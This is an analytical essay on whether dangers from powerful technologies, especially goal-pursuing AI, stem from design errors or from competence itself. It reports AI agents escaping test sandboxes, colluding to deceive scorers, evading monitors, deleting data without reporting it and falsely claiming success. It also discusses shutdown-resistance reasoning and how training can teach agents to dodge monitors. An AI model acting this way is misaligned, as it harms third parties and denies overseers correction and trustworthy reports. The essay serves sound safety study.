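Beliefs about a rival can be wrong. According to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the possibility of a runaway chain reaction with Hitler. Bostrom notes that this may have made Hitler even less enthusiastic about the bomb. If so, the Americans in this story would have risked the world to beat a rival whom the same risk was helping to discourage. Bostrom thinks the leading developer in a race to build superintelligence could face a similar choice between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

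Bostrom separates accidents from failures of coordination by asking whether the people involved would have gone ahead even if they could all have agreed on what to do. If so, the disaster came from bad luck or misjudgement. He intends "surprising strangelets", in which a collider turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter, as a clear example of an accident, because physicists would run the experiment with or without rivals. But he admits that even this case isn't purely an accident, since countries build colliders partly for prestige. Disasters caused purely by error may be quite rare with technologies that states compete over.

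He also suggests treating the strangelet scenario as the extreme case of easy nukes. It might take hundreds of malicious people to devastate civilization with home-made bombs, and one to do it with a deadly enough germ. An experiment with a hidden flaw would do it without anyone malicious being involved.

### Whether weapons are becoming easier to use

The economist Robin Hanson doubted in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that the world is moving towards easy nukes. Many people in the technology industry were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, computers and so on, but Hanson had yet to see data over time that showed this for any of them. The post quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. It also quotes Anders Sandberg, who looked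 at an index of the killing power of weapons. The index rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons had about as much killing power per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

This is good evidence against a steady trend but weaker evidence against a black ball, because a sudden discovery, like that of the nuclear chain reaction, wouldn't show up in earlier data. But that also means Bostrom has no trend from which to estimate the probability of a black ball, so the point gives his hypothesis little support.

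Price alone can also be a misleading guide to whether small groups could build nuclear weapons, because their obstacle is still getting the plutonium or uranium. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000. An American B83 bomb cost even less per kiloton, about $8,000 in 2023 dollars, although the wartime project that built the first bombs cost more than $20 billion.

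Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law". Someone can answer an extreme scenario that favors more government with one that favors less, and it is very hard to weigh the two against each other. Bostrom says little about scenarios that favor less government. He thinks the dangers of strong government are already well known, and he does not claim that his argument settles what to do.

The historical evidence about incentives is richer, but experts disagree about what it means. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. A later estimate, based on a set of near misses, put the chance of the superpowers getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war at less than one in two. But the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller argue that the probability of war was always very low. As with Scott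 Sagan's near misses, we can't tell who is right from the fact that no nuclear war happened.

### Whether to draw faster

Defenders of "Enlightenment values" (political liberty and the technological progress it encourages) accept that the urn may contain black balls, but argue that it also contains an antidote to each one. For example, cheap vaccines and good masks could protect people from an engineered virus, and living farther apart could reduce the damage from easy nukes. If they are right, drawing faster shortens the dangerous time between a weapon and its antidote.

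Suppose a weapon is 10 years away and its antidote is 20 years away, with a 2 per cent risk of disaster in each year between. The chance of disaster is then about 18 per cent. If everything happened twice as fast, the gap would be 5 years and the chance about 10 per cent. But an attacker might need to use the weapon only once, while the antidote would have to be manufactured and distributed to nearly everyone. If that takes 6 of the original 10 years between weapon and antidote, and only research speeds up, the gap is still 8 years and the chance about 15 per cent.

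The argument also assumes that adequate protection is possible. Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability can close when protection becomes affordable, but he thinks there may never be adequate protection against nuclear weapons, and the same could be true of something easier to make. In that case, developing technology faster would only bring the disaster sooner.

### Friendly worlds and vulnerable ones

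Nielsen proposes an alternative, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. He believed this implicitly for most of his life, and thinks most enthusiasts for technology take it for granted. He sees a range of possible positions between this hypothesis and Bostrom's, which are not exact opposites.

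Nielsen thinks the answer depends largely on whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning simple and cheap ways to cause a catastrophe that almost nobody could prevent. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each protected by a thin coating of inert magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide normally puts fires out, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But with a little oxygen and an intense spark, somebody could set the magnesium alight. It would burn hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, and the fire could spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows that the inhabitants could have a perfect safety record and no worrying trend until someone understood enough chemistry to start a fire.

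Nielsen thinks the fact that nature hasn't stumbled on an easy recipe for ruin is generally poor evidence that none exists. Physicists used similar reasoning when they argued from cosmic rays that colliders were safe. But chance has tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter, whereas someone who understands a material can go straight to the dangerous arrangements.

Such examples show that a vulnerable world is possible, but not how likely it is that ours is one. Nielsen doesn't think anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers all future technologies and the different societies that might receive them. Even inventing a cheap device that could kill everyone would not prove that catastrophe had been nearly inevitable. Bostrom leaves the question open for much the same reason, since we can infer little about future inventions from past ones. His main aim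 was to provide concepts for thinking about the problem.

By 2026 Nielsen had come to think it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time than whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true or false. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have wiped out humanity. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten to, though this took a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he argues, bioengineering plausibly lets smaller groups cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost. Because vulnerability also depends on ideas and institutions, he prefers to call it the vulnerable world "problem", which people might solve.

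Vulnerability in this sense is partly measurable. Researchers could try to estimate how many people are able to cause a disaster of a given size, what it would cost them and how quickly both figures are changing. The estimates would have to include accidents as well as attacks. Nielsen's account of the years since 1900 roughly sketches such a record, and a detailed one would partly answer Hanson's objection.

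## Whether AI that pursues goals is dangerous through bad design or through competence

An AI agent could cause a disaster without anyone asking it to, so a count of the people able to cause one would leave it out. A misaligned agent could do great harm only if it was very good at pursuing the wrong goal. On the error view, developers can correct the goal and keep the competence, but on the capability view, the competence that makes an agent useful also makes it hard to control.

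### Why different goals lead to the same means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals give an agent reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The robot compares its possible actions by how likely each is to end with the coffee delivered.
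2. It predicts that if somebody switches it off on the way, the coffee won't arrive.
3. Disabling the switch therefore looks better than leaving it alone, provided that this costs little.
4. The same applies if the goal is to sweep the floor or cure a disease, because a robot that is off can't do those things either.

A robot can have a reason to resist being switched off without fearing death, because being off would usually stop it from achieving its goal. For similar reasons, it may seek money and computing power, which help with most goals. It may also resist changes to the goal itself, since an agent that lets people give it a new goal will probably stop working towards the old one.

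This shows only that an agent has a reason to resist, which other reasons may outweigh. A weak robot that fights its owner is likely to lose, and fetching one cup of coffee takes few resources. The reason is stronger for a capable agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, because it could always use more resources and might be able to get them.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

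*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this reasoning. It models an agent's surroundings as a set of states. The agent's actions move it between states, and a reward function assigns each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. On the left is a switch that turns it off for good, and on the right are three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. If only its long-run average reward matters, the optimal policy is to go to whichever of these four end states has the highest reward and stay there. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and being off gets the highest reward in only 6. In the other 18, the robot does best by avoiding the switch. With 99 rooms, that would be true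 in 99 per cent of the arrangements.

The theorems extend this to much more complicated environments. If the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger side as the smaller. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost is stuck in a single "game over" state, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of end states. For most reward functions, it is therefore optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's normal score.

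They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E means the average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s, and the fraction converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 1/2 when it is off, because it can only get the off state's reward, which averages 1/2. Its power is 3/4 when it can choose freely among the three rooms, because the highest of three such numbers averages 3/4.

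These results answer the complaint that worries about power-seeking project human ambition onto machines, since the proof doesn't assume ambition. But "most" in the theorems counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, and developers don't pick rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. A designer who wants the robot to accept being switched off can choose one of the six suitable arrangements. Similarly, engineers can build bridges even though most ways of arranging steel beams would collapse. The theorems show that safe goals are a minority of possible goals, but they don't show how hard it is to give an agent one of them.

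The proofs also assume an optimal policy, a finite number of states and an agent that knows exactly which state it is in. Real systems rarely meet any of these conditions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a further extension by Krakovna and Kramar, who argue that an agent that has learned a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. It also notes that Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained policies optimize. Training uses reward to shape a system's behaviour, but the trained system may pursue something else, or nothing very consistent, in which case a theorem about what maximizes reward would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

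### Whether rational agents would want power

Philosophers have questioned the thesis even for ideally rational agents. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices it would tend to make. First, it would tend to leave less to chance. Suppose the agent can have either of two certain outcomes or toss a coin between two others, and that the value it places on each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single one, so the toss is the best choice only 29 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for each certain outcome.

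Gallow also finds that agents tend to preserve their desires, as Bostrom had suggested, and to prefer actions that leave more choices open. This preference for more choices can conflict with the tendency to leave less to chance. Seeking power gives an agent more possible plans, which makes it more likely that one of them is the best, but those plans are less predictable. Gallow has "no idea" which tendency would win in a particular case, and concludes that the tendencies support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

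Even the tendency to preserve desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Roughly, it requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and once the agent drops a goal, the requirement no longer covers that goal. One reply is that an agent deciding today whether to allow a change tomorrow will judge the change by today's goal. That seems right for an agent that plans ahead, but then whether it preserves its goals depends on how far ahead it plans.

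Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that the argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, a warehouse full of computers might raise a robot's chance of delivering a cup of coffee by one in a billion, but it isn't obvious that this gives the robot a reason to acquire them.

These replies weaken claims about nearly all possible agents more than claims about the agents companies build. Companies train agents to finish long and difficult tasks rather than giving them random desires, and money, access and time to keep working are usually useful for such tasks.

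### If competence itself is the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well in training, without choosing its goals directly or understanding what the numbers represent. Evolution similarly shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but left them with a taste for sweetness that they can satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with similarly unplanned goals. Whatever those goals were, it could probably achieve them better by using matter and energy that people need to live.

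They also think that competent systems will pursue goals persistently. A system that can finish hard tasks has learned to get around obstacles, and a person who tries to stop it is another obstacle. This is their best argument for the capability view, because customers want an agent that doesn't give up when a task gets difficult.

They still attribute the danger partly to error. The superintelligence in their story has the wrong goal, and they limit their prediction to systems built with anything like today's methods and understanding. They do not rule out a safe superintelligence in principle, but they think nobody knows how to build one and that the first serious failure would leave no one to learn from it. So they expect a malfunction that people can currently avoid only by not building the machine.

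Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, argues that instrumental goals such as acquiring resources arise from an AI system's ordinary operation, not from malfunction. The paper uses Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity, which concerns what must be true for a certain end to be achieved. Bricks aren't by nature part of a house, but anyone who wants a house needs bricks or something like them. In the same way, if developers train a system to plan far ahead and then put it where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources even though nobody specified that goal. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as features because they can't remove them like software bugs. One suggestion is to shorten the period over which a system plans, so that it has less need to preserve itself or build up resources.

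That suggestion shows a weakness in Fourie's argument. Whether an intermediate goal is necessary depends on the agent's final goal, how far ahead it plans and its surroundings, and developers at least partly choose all three. A builder who wants a house needs bricks, but doesn't need to take the neighbours' bricks. Fourie is probably right that any agent pursuing a difficult goal will pursue some intermediate ones, but the dangerous ones may follow only from particular designs. Choosing one of those designs when a safer one would do the job could fairly count as a mistake.

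Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, describes how ordinary training could produce the dangerous kind. An agent earns a reward for completing its mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that breaking the rule raises its chance of success by an amount g, that success is worth R, and that the monitor catches a violation with probability d and imposes a penalty L. Breaking the rule pays whenever

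g × R > d × L

For example, suppose success is worth 10 points and cheating raises the chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent, an average gain of 4 points. If the penalty is 20 points and the monitor catches 30 per cent of violations, the average penalty for cheating is 6 points, so the agent scores higher by obeying. But training may also teach the agent to avoid the monitor. If the monitor then catches only 10 per cent of violations, the average penalty falls to 2 points and the agent scores higher by cheating. In that case, the same training has made the agent more competent and less safe.

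In July 2026, according to Baum, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

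A better monitor would help, but Baum expects the agent to keep finding ways around it. That expectation supports the capability view only as long as developers train agents by optimizing rewards. Baum wants a method that would make a system safer with more training, and so regards the present method as a mistake that people could in principle correct.

### If the design is the mistake

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that the basic mistake is to give a machine a fixed objective to optimize. People can't write down everything they care about, so a capable enough machine will sacrifice something they left out. Russell proposed instead building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, and that learn about them from people's behaviour.

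Russell and colleagues showed how this uncertainty could give a machine a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose a robot thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to its owner. If it acts at once, the average result is +1. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it proposes the plan and lets the owner stop it, the owner will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so the average is half of 10, or +5. In general, if U is the plan's unknown value to the owner,

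E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

which means that deferring to an owner who judges correctly is never worse than acting or shutting down. The robot in this example should keep deferring unless the owner judges wrongly more than 44 per cent of the time.

This result answers the coffee robot example, since the same competence now gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. But that reason disappears if the robot becomes certain what the owner wants, and it weakens if the robot knows much more than the owner about the results of a plan. The proof also assumes that the robot has the goal of satisfying the owner. Developers would still have to train that goal into a large model, and Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't do this reliably.

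Pinker thinks engineers would avoid the mistake without any new theory. In his 2019 chapter *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he separates intelligence from motivation, arguing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". People compete for dominance because evolution shaped them to, and a machine with a different origin need not. That is a good reply to stories about machines that seek power, but it doesn't address the coffee robot, whose only goal is coffee.

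Pinker replies that stories about literal-minded machines refute themselves. The stories require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it, and an AI clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand a request. Pinker expects engineers to develop AI gradually and test it at each stage. Other technologies became safer this way, and death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks in the early twentieth century.

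Evidence from 2026 counts against both halves of this reply. An agent may understand a rule and still break it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, the model GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway. Harm can also occur during testing. Hugging Face came under attack because OpenAI was testing its own agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a mistake in another company's test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking to measure what they could do.

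Pinker could fairly answer that somebody misconfigured the test environment, that the companies disclosed what happened, and that engineers will now build better test environments. All of that fits the error view. But engineers discovered the fault only because the agents could exploit it, and a similar fault will matter more when agents can do more damage.

Pinker also wrote in 2019 that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat". People have since provided that cooperation by giving agents internet access and permission to change software. Pinker's advice about a truly malevolent and tamperproof computer is "Don't build one." That would work, but only by giving up the machine rather than repairing it.

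### Tools and agents

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, would not build agents at all at the most dangerous levels of ability. His "Scientist AI", proposed with colleagues in 2025, would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with explicit probabilities. The system would have no goals in the world, so it would have no reason to acquire resources or resist being switched off. People could still use its answers to cause harm.

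If this worked, it would be strong evidence for the error view, since people would get much of the benefit of superhuman intelligence without its most worrying feature. Medical research, for example, needs explanations and predictions more than it needs a machine that can act on its own.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tool AIs would lose out to agents. A tool has to wait for a person to read its answer and act on it, which is slow and expensive, so a trader or an army that lets the machine act will beat one that doesn't. Branwen also argued that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which experiments to run, which data to learn from and how long to think about a problem, and these choices improve their answers.

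The first of these arguments has held up well. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that by November 2026, AI agents that work together had become pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance and engineering. The second argument is harder for Bengio to answer, because if it is right, a tool would be worse even at science. How strong it is depends on whether a system needs goals in the outside world to choose experiments well, or could recommend them for the information they would provide and leave the decision to a person.

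Branwen's argument is about what people will choose, not what is possible. Companies could all keep to tools if none feared that a rival would switch to agents, so they face the same kind of competition as the racing countries in Bostrom's model and similar ones. But this pressure exists because the ability to act without supervision is valuable, and that ability also makes a misaligned system dangerous, so the capability view looks right on this point.

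Bengio's partial answer is to use the Scientist AI as a guard for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high. Companies could then keep their agents, although the agents would be somewhat slower. But the guard would be a monitor in Baum's sense, and if developers trained agents against it, the agents might learn which harmful actions it rates as less risky than they are.

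### Cheating that spreads, and attempts to stop it

Since 2025, researchers have been able to study these questions in systems that people use. Much of the work concerns reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing the task properly, for example by altering the test that checks its code. This is close to what Russell predicted, since the system optimizes a score that leaves out part of what people wanted.

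In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more broadly. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, examined the danger on a larger scale. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments in which they knew a model could cheat. In simulated tests, the resulting "Hacker-Opus" carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring.

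The misbehaviour can be traced to the choice of training tasks, and developers could remove the tasks that reward cheating, if they can find them. That supports the error view. The study also found no evidence that Hacker-Opus tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek rewards beyond the current task. This result fits the theory of instrumental convergence, whose predictions depend on how far ahead an agent plans. A system that pursues only a high score on its present task has little reason to protect itself afterwards, though a simple reading of the theory might have predicted that it would. The result does not show how a model with longer-term goals would behave.

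Finding every task that rewards cheating is difficult, so researchers have also tried to stop the cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a method called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions are changed slightly to say that cheating is acceptable on those tasks. The model may still cheat, but it learns to treat cheating as permitted and not as a way of defying people. The change largely stopped the wider misbehaviour. Inoculation prompting takes little effort and leaves the model's abilities in place, so it is a good example of the kind of repair we would expect to find if the error view is right.

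Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for misbehaviour that such repairs might miss. Earlier work had found that a model trained to write insecure code may begin to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, although nothing in the training mentioned either. The team tried three repairs: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training the model on good examples afterwards, and changing the instructions to make the bad behaviour acceptable.

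All three appeared to work when the researchers asked ordinary questions, but the misbehaviour came back when a question resembled the bad training examples. In the mixing experiment, the cue was an instruction to answer in a format used in programming, even if the question had nothing to do with code.

| Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With the programming cue, after training on 20% insecure code | With the programming cue, after training on 90% insecure code |
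|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Another model was trained on recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers when users said they were bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7 per cent of the time when users said they were bored on a fishing trip. Training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation did not fully remove the problem in a model that had earlier been trained on insecure code. In models trained with inoculation prompting, an instruction similar in form to the training prompt could trigger the misbehaviour even if it meant the opposite.

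These experiments were small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues say. The repairs often lowered the rate of misbehaviour, even when the cue was present. Inoculation prompting worked better, though still not perfectly, when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, which is closer to how companies use the method. Another study, on Anthropic's alignment blog, found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. So the error is at least partly fixable, but a developer may believe it is gone when ordinary tests have only stopped detecting it. A more capable system would probably face a wider range of situations after release, including ones that resemble some forgotten part of its training.

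### How often current agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model works through 25 scenarios several times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in shared file storage. According to Faisal, one agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

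The cheating rates published in December 2026 ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 14.1 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. Some of the most capable models were among those that cheated least, but they should have cheated most if competence alone made agents cheat. Something developers do clearly makes a large difference, which is good evidence for the error view.

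The differences between the best models are less certain. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Even a low rate can add up over many runs. If each run had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. This matters little if the result is a deleted file, but if the result could be a catastrophe, the acceptable rate would be far lower than 25 scenarios can measure.

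Telling agents not to cheat also helps only partly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the computers that ran the test. This looks like a small-scale version of the persistence that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

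Agents in ordinary use misbehave too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2 per cent contained one of an agent misrepresenting its success. One agent removed a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

The assumption that runs are independent is too optimistic when agents work together. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no earlier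 work. This seems to fit Perrow's argument, since each agent may look safe when tested separately while the connections between them let a fault spread. As in air traffic control, designers could loosen those connections, for example by hiding rejected work from other agents, but they would lose some of the benefit of teamwork.

### What limited abilities may hide

A model can behave well in a test for different reasons. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it forms an idea of what its grader rewards and acts on that idea. Such a model might seek the grader's approval as an end in itself, or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Both kinds would score well while they believed a grader was watching, so evaluators can't tell from a low cheating rate which kind they tested, or whether the model has learned to do its job honestly.

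Monitoring has similar limits. Britain's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. According to The Decoder, the institute also warns that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, since more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage.

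Current agents may be too limited to cause a catastrophe, so the absence of one so far is poor evidence that developers have solved the problem. The experiments do show that developers can greatly reduce many kinds of misbehaviour without making models useless, which is more than the bleakest capability arguments would lead one to expect. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all these results, however, because their prediction concerns a system able to defeat the people who would correct it. Current agents are weak enough for engineers to study their failures and try again. For the error view to hold for more capable systems, developers would need repairs that work the first time, because a failure could be too dangerous to learn from.

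## Whether the dangerous part can be removed and the useful part kept

Developers can't easily tell whether they have trained a bad habit out of an AI agent or only hidden it from their tests. It would be safer to leave the dangerous part of a technology out from the start, if the useful part can work without it. Checking whether it can is probably the best way to decide between the error view and the capability view. Leaving the danger in is a mistake if people can remove it and lose little of the benefit, but the danger comes from the capability itself if removing it also removes most of the benefit.

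Pinker's food processor loses nothing by having a safety guard, while the drug-design model relied on the same ability to avoid poisons and to find them. Most technologies fall somewhere between these extremes, so the answer is a matter of degree. Removing the dangerous part also achieves little if it is easy to put back and many people have the technology.

### Mirror molecules without mirror organisms

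Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known life almost always uses the same form of each. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but Glickstein and colleagues (2026) say in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the research organization RAND, that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, warned against creating mirror life in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They were mainly worried about bacteria. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. McCarty and Moorhouse write in *The Dangers of Mirrored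 Life* that, according to the 300-page technical report behind the warning, such organisms could spread quickly across the world, infect people fatally and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. McCarty and Moorhouse call the risks uncertain but think it best not to find out.

Katarzyna Adamala had worked towards making mirror cells. She told Scientific American in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she now fears irreversible ecological damage and loss of life. Her earlier goal was a mistake by the narrower test, since she gave it up once she understood the likely effects. She gave it up before anyone had built a mirror cell, so mirror life is more like the calculation about igniting the atmosphere than like CFCs.

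The useful part of mirror-life research is mostly the molecules. Mirror-image chemicals could help scientists find more effective medicines, as Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. One reason is that a mirror drug may last longer in the body, because enzymes fit ordinary molecules and tend to break mirror ones down slowly. Such a drug could have bad side effects, but it can't multiply and spread from person to person. Chemists can also make many mirror molecules without using any living thing. Giving up mirror organisms would mean losing a possible way to manufacture these molecules cheaply and a chance to learn something about how life works. That is a small loss compared with giving up nuclear power or quantum mechanics.

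So mirror life is one of the best cases for the error view. Scientists seem to see it that way too. Ireland quotes the biologist John Glass, who says that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating it would be a very bad idea.

They agree less about where to stop. The machinery that would make large mirror molecules cheaply would also be part of a mirror cell. A ban on finished organisms would still allow most of the steps towards making one, whereas a ban on the machinery would hold back some medical research. In *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, Tucholski (2026) describes a similar difficulty with artificial cells, which range from chemical mixtures that can't reproduce to cells that contain a genome. Tucholski argues that rules based on fixed categories of organism fit such cases badly, so oversight should depend on what a system can do and where people will use it. For mirror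 biology, the obvious property to regulate would be the ability to reproduce.

Several of the scientists behind the warning planned meetings in France, Britain and Singapore during 2025 to examine the findings and discuss what to do. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that by June 2026 some scientists were pushing to ban, or at least heavily restrict, the research. Official policy has moved more slowly. In November 2026 Glickstein and colleagues were still explaining the basic facts to policymakers who might be new to the subject, and they called the policy discussions "emerging".

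A voluntary agreement not to build mirror bacteria should hold reasonably well among scientists who want new medicines, since they have little to gain from building one. It offers no protection against the few people who would like to destroy civilization. Mirror bacteria would be useful to them because they are dangerous, so the danger can't be removed and the usefulness kept. These people couldn't build a mirror organism today, but work on mirror molecules may gradually make it easier.

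### Leaving hazardous text out of a model's training

Companies usually add safeguards to a language model after it has learned from a huge collection of text. They train it to refuse dangerous requests or try to suppress particular knowledge ("unlearning"). Much of the knowledge tends to survive, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that later training typically puts a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

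This is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People have repeatedly reversed the safeguards on such models at little cost, and a developer can't recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to stop a model from learning hazardous biology in the first place. Their full procedure has four steps:

1. An AI model reads about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology and draws up a list of their key terms.
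2. A program searches all the training data for those terms. It keeps every document that contains fewer than two of them, which is about 92 per cent of the collection.
3. A small AI model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to be hazardous. The filter discards those that score above a set threshold.
4. The developers train a new model from scratch on whatever is left.

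The second step is crude, but it takes very little computing power and leaves far fewer documents for the third step. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that went into training. To be sure of catching the hazardous documents, the team skipped the third step for the main phase of training and discarded everything the search had flagged. In the final phase they compared the two approaches. Discarding every flagged document removed 9.4 per cent of the collection, and adding the third step reduced this to 5.0 per cent.

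The team then compared the filtered models with one trained on everything, using a public test of harmless facts related to biological weapons to measure lost knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on this test, compared with 25 for random guessing. The team therefore removed the questions that other models could guess and added a harder format that never shows the answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format and scored lower than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, although the best safeguard added after training suppressed slightly more knowledge.

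The filtered models seemed to keep their general ability, with no apparent loss on tests of everyday reasoning, reading and 53 school and university subjects outside the life sciences.

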